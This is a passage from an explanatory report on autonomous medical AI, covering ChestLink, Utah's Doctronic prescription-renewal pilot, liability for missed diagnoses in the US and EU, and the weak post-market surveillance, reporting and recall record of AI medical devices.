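A test by Plesner and colleagues in the Copenhagen region, published in *Radiology* in 2023, suggests that the saving can be much smaller. It covered 1,529 patients from emergency departments, outpatient clinics and wards. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and all but one of the 617 critical ones, but it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Including the ten abnormal X-rays it cleared by mistake, it would remove about one X-ray in twelve from the radiologists' list. Patients sent for hospital X-rays are often ill, and the saving should be larger where more of them are healthy.

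It is hard to find out how much hospitals use ChestLink without supervision. The Swedish imaging company Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit in March 2026 and completed the purchase in April (Sectra, 2026). Its announcement described Oxipit's products as in use in several markets but didn't give the number of hospitals where ChestLink works alone. Sectra expected the purchase to have no material effect on its sales or profit that year, which suggests that Oxipit was still a small business four years after the CE mark. Leiden University Medical Center uses all of Oxipit's products, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit AI CT application deployed at LUMC*, but it may not use ChestLink unsupervised, since a hospital can also have a radiologist check ChestLink's reports.

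Professional opposition may have held ChestLink back, but no published evidence isolates its effect. The modest saving and EU radiation law are also plausible causes. The law makes a health practitioner responsible for the clinical evaluation of each exposure's results. A CE mark doesn't change this, so a hospital has to find out whether its own country lets software evaluate an X-ray alone.

### Utah's prescription pilot

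The most heated dispute of 2026 was about Doctronic, an AI service that FDA has not authorised. In January, it began handling some prescription renewals for Utah residents. The state allowed this by agreeing not to enforce certain professional rules for 12 months. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a renewal costs $4 and the service covers about 190 medicines. For each group of medicines, Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system is meant to work alone and call a clinician when its rules require one.

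Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to the state in April asking it to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a fresh judgement about dose, side effects and drug interactions, and complained that the state had told it about the agreement only after the service went live. Its chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

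The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and that the AI could not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

Each side has accused the other of being influenced by money. The board wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety, and the state denied having any interest in a company's profits. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose template bills would license AI medical services, told the Associated Press that resistance comes mainly from doctors' economic fears.

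The early results do not settle the argument. The AI completed nearly 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. That would be about 2% if physicians reviewed every renewal the AI completed.

The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Utah has nonetheless kept expanding its programme. By October it included pilots with three more companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). The state has also authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, though a doctor must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*,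 2026). At federal level, after FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI, lawyers have questioned how far the agency's authority extends to devices that can do a doctor's job (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

### Telling a safety objection from a defence of income

Most doctors who object to a machine would lose work to it, so having something to lose doesn't tell us much about whether they are right. Four questions are more useful:

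1. Does the objector name a particular harm and the evidence that would settle the matter?
2. Would the objector hold doctors to the same standard?
3. Do people with no income at stake, or with the opposite interest, raise the same objection?
4. Would the proposed remedy reduce the harm, or only keep the work with the profession?

The Utah doctors do well on the first question because they name specific risks, such as bleeding from blood thinners and renewing a drug such as levothyroxine without the blood tests that keep it safe. In response to some of these concerns, the state removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeat.

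They do less well on the second. In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic asserts that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The office made the same comparison with ordinary practice in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). When considering whether to require access to patients' health records, it weighed the benefits of access against the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. If ordinary refills often get little attention, a 2% rate of disputed renewals might be no worse than normal. Two physicians could find out by reviewing several hundred ordinary refills in the same way.

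On the third question, some support comes from outside the board. Researchers from several universities and a Boston hospital noted in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. A refill itself earns a doctor little. The income at risk comes mainly from the appointment that a refill request might have prompted, which is also when the doctor would notice a change in the patient's health.

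The fourth question is hard to answer here because physician review of every refill would both protect patients and keep work with physicians. An objection can be both a real safety concern and a defence of income. The anaesthesiologists who opposed Sedasys stood to lose fees, but FDA's device centre shared their clinical concerns. Anaesthesiologists at Virginia Mason, who were short-staffed and had little to lose, supported the machine, which suggests that doctors' interests affect how they weigh a risk even when the risk is real.

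When an objection has both motives, the practical response is to accept the part that evidence can test and agree on when the testing will end. A hospital could agree that radiologists will check every X-ray the software calls normal until they have checked 3,000. If they find no serious misses, the rule of three puts the true rate of such misses below about one in 1,000, and the radiologists can then check only a sample. An objector who is mainly worried about safety should be willing to negotiate how many X-rays are checked first.

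The same questions apply to a machine's supporters. Doctronic has an interest in the pilot's success. It also employs the telehealth doctors who see the patients the AI passes on, so it could earn money from those cases too.

### One missed diagnosis under three kinds of claim

Suppose a woman with diabetes has retinopathy that needs a specialist. Her primary care clinic photographs her eyes, the software gives a negative result, and nobody refers her. Fourteen months later, she loses much of the sight in one eye because of bleeding. In the United States, she could bring three kinds of claim.

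To prove malpractice, a patient must show that a clinician owed her care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and injured her as a result. Product liability is a claim against the maker for a defect in design or manufacture, or for inadequate warnings. A hospital or clinic can be liable both for its employees' negligence and for its own failures, such as choosing unsuitable equipment or not training staff.

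| Claim | An eye doctor reviewed the software's output | No clinician reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | She argues that a competent doctor would have seen the disease. This is an ordinary claim, and the eye doctor is the main defendant. | There is no reader to sue. She has to show that the primary care doctor misused the test or ignored other signs, such as blurred vision. |
| Product liability | The maker answers that its software only advised and the doctor decided. | The maker has no reader to blame, but can answer that the software performed as its label described. |
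| Hospital liability | The hospital answers for the eye doctor if it employs her, and for its own failings if it gave her too little time. | The case depends on the hospital's own decisions about the software, the camera, training and follow-up. |

Removing the reviewer removes the person who is easiest to sue. Hanhart and colleagues ask whether responsibility for a missed case should then fall on the clinician who used the software, its developer, or an ophthalmologist who never saw the patient. They also say that most makers disclaim liability in their contracts, so doctors who do review the output become "liability sinks", answerable for decisions over which they have little control.

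A missed case does not prove that the software was defective. The clinic in the earlier example scans 600 people a year. About 61 of those with readable images have disease, and software with IDx-DR's trial sensitivity misses eight of them. The maker disclosed that error rate, and FDA accepted it. To prove a defect, a patient whose disease was missed would need more evidence, such as a practical design that would have caught it, or proof that the software did worse than its label claimed. In some states she might first have to argue that software counts as a "product".

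She must also prove that the missed diagnosis caused her loss. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 patients like her go blind in one eye without treatment and 15 do with it. Treatment would have prevented 25 of those 40 cases, or 62.5%, so the missed diagnosis more likely than not caused her blindness. If treatment reduced the number only to 25, it would have prevented 15 cases, or 37.5%, and her claim would fail under the usual rule. Some states let patients recover part of the damages for a lost chance.

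### When federal law protects the maker

How a device reached the US market can decide whether a patient can sue its maker. A 1976 law bars states from setting safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, a barrier lawyers call preemption. Courts treat many injury claims as state requirements, because a jury that finds a design defective is in effect telling the company to use another design.

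In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue over a failed pacemaker lead that had entered the market through 510(k). The justices reasoned that FDA had compared the device with an older one and had not required any particular design. At the time, FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval. FDA now says its 510(k) reviews are much more thorough, but *Lohr* is still the leading case, and most claims over 510(k) devices can go ahead.

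*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result for devices with premarket approval. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The Court ruled eight to one that premarket approval imposes federal requirements, because FDA reviews the design itself and the maker may not change it significantly without permission. Claims that FDA should have required something safer therefore fail. A patient can still sue if the maker broke a federal rule, for example by departing from the approved manufacturing process, and state law imposes the same duty. In another case, the Court barred claims that rest only on the maker having deceived FDA.

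**De Novo devices**, such as the original IDx-DR, fall between the two cases, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on them. A maker could argue that FDA directly judged the device's safety and effectiveness and wrote special controls for it. The controls for retinal software, for example, cover clinical testing and user training. A patient could answer that the controls leave most of the design to the company, and that De Novo puts a device in the same risk classes as most 510(k) products. The patient's argument looks stronger when the complaint is about design, and the maker's looks stronger when the complaint directly contradicts a special control. A hospital should assume that the maker might win and check who would then have to pay.

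Preemption protects manufacturers but not doctors or hospitals, so premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review, can leave clinicians more exposed to lawsuits. A patient injured by Sedasys, which had this approval, would have struggled to challenge its design in court and so would have had more reason to sue the team using it. The maker of a system that FDA has not authorised, such as Doctronic, has no approval to rely on.

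### Makers that accept liability

The AMA argues that whoever can best control the risk should bear it. Under a policy it adopted in 2019, developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for harm caused directly by system failure or misdiagnosis, carry suitable insurance and write this into their contracts. Anyone else who requires a clinician to use an AI system, and so prevents the clinician from avoiding harm, should be liable for that harm. The policy would benefit the AMA's members, but its reasoning is sound for autonomous systems because a clinic cannot inspect the algorithm or correct a result that no clinician reviews.

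Digital Diagnostics accepts liability by contract for diagnostic errors by its retinal software, an arrangement that Hanhart and colleagues call innovative but exceptional. It helps clinics but does not protect them from every claim. A patient can still sue the clinic, and such a promise would not normally cover other mistakes, such as a nurse photographing the wrong patient or nobody sending a referral.

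The promise also depends on the maker having enough money to pay claims. A flaw in an algorithm can affect every clinic that uses it at once, whereas a doctor's misreadings harm only that doctor's patients. If 1,000 clinics each had eight missed cases a year, and one miss in 1,000 led to a $500,000 payment, the maker would pay $4 million a year. A faulty update that doubled the misses at every clinic would double that cost in the same year. A clinic should therefore ask the maker for its insurance policy's limits and exclusions, and ask its own malpractice insurer for a written view of the arrangement.

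Utah's agreement with Doctronic divides responsibility but can still leave patients unsure whom to pursue. Michelle McOmber, head of the Utah Medical Association, asked MedPage Today (2026) whose name a refill is under "and who has liability?", and the agreement is clearer on the first question than the second. Doctronic must protect the state against claims. The state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients keep their legal remedies, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers report, according to Nonalgorithmic, that Doctronic's terms of service deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The agreement also releases the company from the usual duty to give patients a medical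 record, which an injured patient would need as evidence.

### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

When a clinician does review the output, a jury may have to decide whether it was reasonable to follow or overrule the software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor received treatment advice from an AI and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more favourably for following advice to give standard care, but rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care brought no similar benefit.

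In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked participants to judge cases in which a radiologist had missed a diagnosis. When the radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, about 56% of participants sided with the patient. About 73% did when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. A lung cancer case showed a similar pattern, with 65% siding with the patient when no AI was used, 79% when the radiologist had dismissed the AI's finding, and 64% when the AI had also missed the cancer.

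So a radiologist who overrules a correct alert faces extra legal risk, while one who agrees with a wrong all-clear gains little protection. That could push doctors to act on every alert, which would cause many false alarms with software like the early mammography aids. Disclosing the AI's error rates may help. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants how often its alerts were wrong reduced the 73% to about 49%, though the effect was much smaller in the cancer case.

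These experiments used short written stories, without the deliberation and competing experts of a trial, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The experiments also do not show how jurors would treat a clinic that used an autonomous system with no clinician to blame. There are few real cases, although patients have sued over TruDi, an AI-assisted surgical navigation system.

### The new European rules

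The EU is making it easier to sue manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product, a question still unsettled in some US courts.

A patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Makers can be liable for defects that arise later from updates they control, or from their failure to supply an update needed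 for safety. They cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

For the woman with the missed retinopathy, these rules would help most if the software had done worse than promised. They would help less if it had performed as described and she was one of the 13% of cases it misses, because the court would still ask what level of safety the public is entitled to expect. National law would still govern her claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

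A product's sale date will matter for years, because software already on the market stays under the old rules unless the maker modifies it substantially, in which case the modified version can count as new. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and must wait for the national law.

### Does unclear liability prevent adoption?

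In AMA surveys, doctors have put protection from liability for AI errors among the things that would most encourage them to use AI. But these surveys only record what doctors say they want, and a doctor who worries about liability can still use a product that pays well or saves time.

Actual use gives the claim little support. Computer-aided detection for mammograms and software that looks for heart dysfunction in electrocardiograms spread quickly among Medicare patients without any special rule on liability. Both left the decision to a doctor, so the doctor's responsibility was unwelcome but fairly clear.

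Autonomous retinal screening is a better test of whether liability is the main obstacle, because its best-known maker removed much of the uncertainty about who is liable. If liability had been the main obstacle, clinics should have adopted that maker's system, IDx-DR, quickly, but billing records show very little use of any brand up to the end of 2023. Some clinics may not have known about the maker's liability offer or trusted it, but low payment, unreadable photographs and competition from human readers explain more of the slow uptake.

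Liability could matter more for a system like ChestLink, where a single missed tumour could be fatal and no doctor sees the image. It could also deter hospitals from buying a system at all, which billing data cannot show. A good test would compare similar hospitals that receive the same product at the same price, with the maker accepting liability at only half of them. Without such a test, the evidence suggests that unclear liability slows some purchases but is rarely the main reason an authorised system goes unused.

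## Detecting failures after authorisation

A manufacturer's promise to pay for diagnostic errors helps only if someone notices the errors. Once a device is on sale, the FDA depends heavily on reports from manufacturers and users. This works tolerably for obvious failures, such as a pump stopping, but much less well for software whose error rate rises slightly.

### How a report reaches FDA

US rules give manufacturers and health facilities different duties, which FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out:

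| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions likely to do so if they happened again | FDA | 30 days after learning of the event, or 5 working days if the danger calls for urgent action |
| Hospital or other facility | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
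| Hospital or other facility | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or FDA if nobody knows who made the device | 10 working days |

Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions. The definition of a facility excludes physicians' offices, so a primary care doctor who runs a retinal screener in her own practice doesn't have to report anything, even a death, though she and patients can report voluntarily. Most information therefore passes through the manufacturer, which can report only what it hears about.

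Typically, a user complains to the company, which has to evaluate the complaint and decide whether it is reportable. If so, the report goes into MAUDE, FDA's public database of device problems. Each report gives the type of event, the device, the date and place, the reporter's occupation, one or more codes for the problem, and a written account, often with the company's own findings. FDA receives over two million reports a year and reviews every one, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. If a report or a cluster of them looks serious, the agency can question the company, inspect its factory, warn hospitals, order a study or press for a recall. The company often acts before FDA does because it sees the complaints earlier.

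Many device problems are never reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pools surveys of health professionals. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, and the two figures come from partly different sets of studies, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much goes unreported.

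Companies can also combine several events in one report. FDA openly lets some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that FDA had also continued to allow summary reporting under exemptions it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the company chose a code meaning it had found no problem with the device or its use. In another 11%, the company wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from anyone counting reports.

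FDA is replacing MAUDE with AEMS, a system that covers all the products the agency regulates. In March 2026, it promised to move device reports into AEMS by the end of May and to publish them in real time. The law firm briefing *Adverse Events Centralized* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) points out that AEMS adds sorting and charts but leaves companies' reporting duties unchanged. Outsiders will see reports sooner, but the reports will contain much the same information.

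### What the reports leave out

MAUDE records reports of problems with a device but not how many times the device was used. Twenty reports could come from 1,000 uses or from a million. FDA warns that these reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it.

**Suitable categories.** The report form has three types of event: death, injury and malfunction. The codes for device problems are more detailed, but just one of their 27 top-level categories covers all software problems, including those with AI, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In data from openFDA, the agency's public data service, the most common code between May and September 2026 was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", with 161,618 uses. That description fits both a glucose meter that reads a little low and a program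 that misses a cancer. In 14,605 cases, the reporter picked a code meaning that no suitable code existed. These counts cover every kind of device, and AI accounts for only a small part of them.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong with it. This fault can be detected only across the group, but the reporting system collects single cases.

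A yes-or-no screener has the same problem. In its trial, IDx-DR missed about 13 of every 100 people with the disease, so one missed patient doesn't show that the software has got worse. The clinic may also never hear of the miss, because the patient goes home reassured and whoever finds the disease a year later may not know that software analysed the earlier photograph.

One false negative that did reach MAUDE shows how much reporting can depend on luck. In January 2019, a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a heart scan to assess blood flow in the coronary arteries, gave a hospital patient a negative result. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a new scan showed that the first result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported the event as an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts rather than its software. If the pain had not sent the patient back to hospital, probably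 nobody would have reported the error.

Useless tools also go unreported. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors who ignore a triage tool because they find it unhelpful. No one is hurt and nothing has malfunctioned, so no one files a report, even though the hospital has bought a tool that doesn't help.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues looked for reports on AI devices that FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. Their data cover 823 devices and only 943 reports. Of these, 91% described malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Basic facts were missing more often than usual:

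| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The lack of location in these reports matters most for software that depends on local conditions. If a program works badly with one model of camera, the first clue might be that all the complaints come from clinics using that camera, which the reports would not show.

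Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a glucose meter with a phone app, account for 594 of the 943 reports. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, or the products may get more use, so the high counts do not show that these products are the worst. Many of the glucose meter reports described mistakes by users, such as testing with an expired strip. Both deaths in the data involved that meter, but neither report suggested that the meter was to blame. A system that relays alarms from heart monitors had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

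*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 reports for only 36 of the 691 devices it examined, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The lack of reports for the other 655 devices does not show that they had no problems.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices in FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern ordinary hardware, or software errors that the person filing the report did not recognise.

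The manufacturer usually investigates its own device, and outsiders can rarely check its findings. At least 16 of the reports said that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that the device had missed one event, and that some of the other reports arose from how it displayed data. This account may be right, but the company declined to explain each incident fully.

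### TruDi: a rise in reports that nobody can interpret

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows the surgeon where the instruments are inside the patient's head. The surgeon remains in charge but relies on the system where he cannot see. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

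In roughly three years on the market before that, FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters. The reports, all unconfirmed, describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments. According to the reports, one patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

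Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation on 23 June 2022 and sued in a Dallas County court, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he did not know he was near the carotid artery. Donna Fernihough, who had the same surgeon in May 2023, alleges in federal court that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in parts of it. Reuters could not verify these claims, because a court order protects the supporting documents. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

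Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, a ninefold increase in the yearly number. Without the number of operations, we can't tell whether the rate of reports per operation also rose. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgeons used TruDi 1,000 times a year before the change, which gives 2.7 reports per 1,000 operations. If use then grew to 9,000 operations a year, 100 reports in four years would be 2.8 per 1,000, almost the same rate. If use only doubled, the rate would be 12.5 per 1,000, nearly five times as high. Integra could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the number of operations for each software version.

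Even a higher rate would not prove that AI was responsible. Several people can report the same incident, and a lawsuit or a safety notice can prompt reports that nobody would otherwise have filed. Acclarent sent such a notice in September 2023, asking customers to report any problems. Software updates also change many things at once.

That notice contains the best evidence that the software could mislead a surgeon. One version displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records 141 affected units and gives the cause as "Software Design Change". It lists leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the skull base among the possible harms. The record does not mention AI, and the fault affected only two models of curette. Both lawsuits concern balloon procedures, and Reuters' account does not link them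 to this fault. But the company found the fault and could describe it exactly, which no one could have done from the 100 reports alone.

To find out whether the AI caused harm, investigators would need a log of each operation showing the software version, whether the surgeon had switched on the AI features, and how far the displayed position was from the true one. The courts may obtain some of this information. In January 2025, Ralph's lawyers asked for an order requiring the surgeon, who is not a defendant, to hand over evidence.

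### A fall in sensitivity that produces no reports

Someone noticed the injuries in the TruDi cases, but a screening program can get much worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a group of clinics screens 1,000 people a month with software as accurate as IDx-DR was in its trial, and 5% of those people have disease that needs a specialist. The clinics then buy new cameras, and sensitivity falls from 87% to 77% while specificity stays the same.

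| Each month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 43.5 | 38.5 |
| Missed | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Healthy people flagged by mistake | 88 | 88 |
| All positive results | 132 | 127 |

The software now misses 77% more people with the disease, but the clinics see only five fewer positive results a month. The monthly number of positives varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.132 × 0.868), or about 11, so anything from 111 to 153 would be unremarkable. A manager watching this number would need about 27 months to have a good chance of spotting the fall, and even then could not be sure of the reason, because positive results would fall by the same amount if the share of patients with the disease dropped from 5% to 4.4%.

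A better method is to have an expert re-read some of the photographs that the software cleared. Many clinics would consider a 10% sample generous. That is 87 photographs a month, which would contain on average 0.65 missed cases before the software's performance fell and 1.15 after, so the expert would find about one a month either way.

If the expert instead re-reads every negative for two months, about 1,740 photographs, the expected number of missed cases is 13 at the old sensitivity and 23 at the new one. The clinics could decide in advance to investigate if they find 20 or more. Assuming that misses occur independently (a Poisson distribution), this rule would trigger an investigation about 4% of the time at the old sensitivity and about 76% of the time at the new one. The 10% sample would take 20 months to cover as many photographs, and by then the software would have missed 100 more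 patients than at its old sensitivity.

Re-reading everything removes much of the reason for buying the software, so it makes sense only for a short period, for instance after a change of camera. Other methods need fewer readings:

| Method | Missed cases found per month, before and after | Time to a 76% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read a random 10% of negatives | 0.65 and 1.15 | 20 months |
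| Re-read every negative | 6.5 and 11.5 | 2 months |
| Re-read the 10% of negatives that came closest to being positive | 3.25 and 5.75 | 4 months |
| Collect later eye examinations for half of the negatives | 3.25 and 5.75 | 4 months of patients, plus the wait for their examinations |

The third method takes no more work than the first and is five times as fast, but it assumes that half of the missed cases are among the closest calls. It also needs the software's internal score, which the clinic may not be able to see. If the new cameras caused the software to score diseased eyes as clearly healthy, this audit would overlook them. The fourth method needs no extra reading, but it takes about 16 months if patients have their next examination a year later, and some of them will have developed the disease between examinations.

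Two cheaper checks can catch particular causes. The maker can run the software every month on a fixed set of stored photographs. The answers should be identical each time unless someone has changed the software, so even one difference is worth investigating. This would catch a faulty update at the next run, but it would not catch the new cameras. To look for problems like those, the clinic can track the share of photographs that the software can't read. If that share doubled from 5% to 10%, the monthly count would rise from 50 to 100, when it normally varies by about 7. A rise that large would be a reason to start re-reading negatives, although sensitivity can also fall while the share of unreadable photographs stays the same.

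If a faulty update affects every customer, a maker that pools 10% samples from ten groups of this size can detect the fault in two months. A problem with one group's cameras would not show up in the pooled figures, so the clinics still need their own checks.

### Duties to go looking for problems

Regulators can also require a company to collect data, which avoids waiting for complaints.

In the United States, FDA can make a post-approval study a condition of premarket approval, but few AI devices come to market through that route. According to Babic and colleagues, all but two of the 882 AI devices that FDA listed for 2010 to 2023 used the 510(k) or De Novo routes.

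FDA can also order a company to monitor a device already in use, under what is known as a 522 order after the relevant section of the law. These orders can cover moderate- or high-risk devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, as well as certain implants and other devices, whichever route they took to market. The company has 30 days to propose a plan and must begin surveillance within 15 months of the order. This power could cover much diagnostic software, but FDA has to decide to use it, and usually does so because it already suspects a problem, which it would have no reason to do if a device's sensitivity fell without anyone noticing.

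The European Union, by contrast, requires every manufacturer to have a surveillance plan from the day its device goes on sale. The plan must include clinical follow-up or a justification for omitting it. For a class IIb device such as ChestLink, the manufacturer must update its safety report every year. Manufacturers must also tell the authorities about a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This last duty comes closest to catching an error that shows only in a group, but it depends on the manufacturer counting wrong results, and a manufacturer that never re-reads negatives will find few of them.

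| Duty | What triggers it | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US post-approval study | Premarket approval | Hardly any AI devices take this route |
| US surveillance order | A decision by FDA | Usually follows a suspicion |
| EU surveillance and follow-up plan | Sale of the device | The company chooses most of the methods |

A required study doesn't always produce an answer, as the two terminated studies of Sedasys showed. In 2015, the US Government Accountability Office found that roughly a fifth of the post-approval studies FDA had ordered since 2007 were complete, and most of the others were still running. Nearly nine in ten of the surveillance studies ordered since 2008 were inactive, but these included studies that FDA had merged or had ended when companies stopped selling the product. These figures are old and come mostly from implants and other hardware, so they are weak evidence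 of how a software company would behave. Outsiders can't calculate a completion rate for diagnostic software in Europe, because companies do not have to publish their follow-up plans or results.

Babic and colleagues suggest something between a complaint and a full study. Every three months, a manufacturer would tell FDA about significant changes to its training data or to the conditions in which clinics use the device, and would check how well the device performs in different groups of patients. This would address the right problem, but the manufacturer would still need to know which patients had the disease. For a screening device, that means paying someone to re-read the cases it called negative.

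### FDA's request for comment

FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) notes that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as patients, equipment and practice change. FDA asked companies, hospitals and others which measures they use after launch, where they get their data, how they divide the work between automatic monitoring and human review, and what drop in performance prompts them to act. It wanted methods already in use on a large scale in clinics. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. FDA stated that the document was neither draft nor final guidance and proposed no policy.

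In August 2026, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from fixed answers. The agency again asked for views on monitoring after sale, among other topics. These devices are harder to monitor because an auditor who re-reads a written answer has to judge more than a yes or no.

The FDA also has fewer people to work on this. Reuters reports that one unit lost about 15 of its 40 staff in early 2025. Its scientists tried to break AI models and checked whether their performance deteriorated. Another unit, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its 30 staff. The health department says the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

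Neither document requires anyone to measure a device's sensitivity after launch. A clinic that wants this done has to write it into the purchase contract, including who runs the stored photographs through the software each month, whether the clinic can see the software's scores, and who pays the expert to re-read photographs the software graded negative when the cameras change.

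## Recalling a system in use: AI devices in general and automated insulin delivery

When someone finds a fault, the maker usually has to correct the device or take it back. A clinic can switch off a faulty retinal screener and send its photographs to a human reader for a few weeks, but someone whose insulin comes from a machine needs a replacement within hours.

### How often makers recall AI devices

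Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). About 8% of devices had been recalled by the fifth year after clearance. That share is not unusual, since FDA's figure of under 2% a year for all 510(k) devices would allow nearly 10% in five years, and that figure excludes the mildest class of recall.

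The timing of the recalls is more worrying: of the 60 devices' 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The number of events is high because Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault in two pump models could count twice. But the early peak also appears when only each device's first recall is counted, with 3.4% of devices having one within a year of clearance and 8.2% within five years.

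Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the paper, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the lack of trials is "one of the most important drivers of the recalls".

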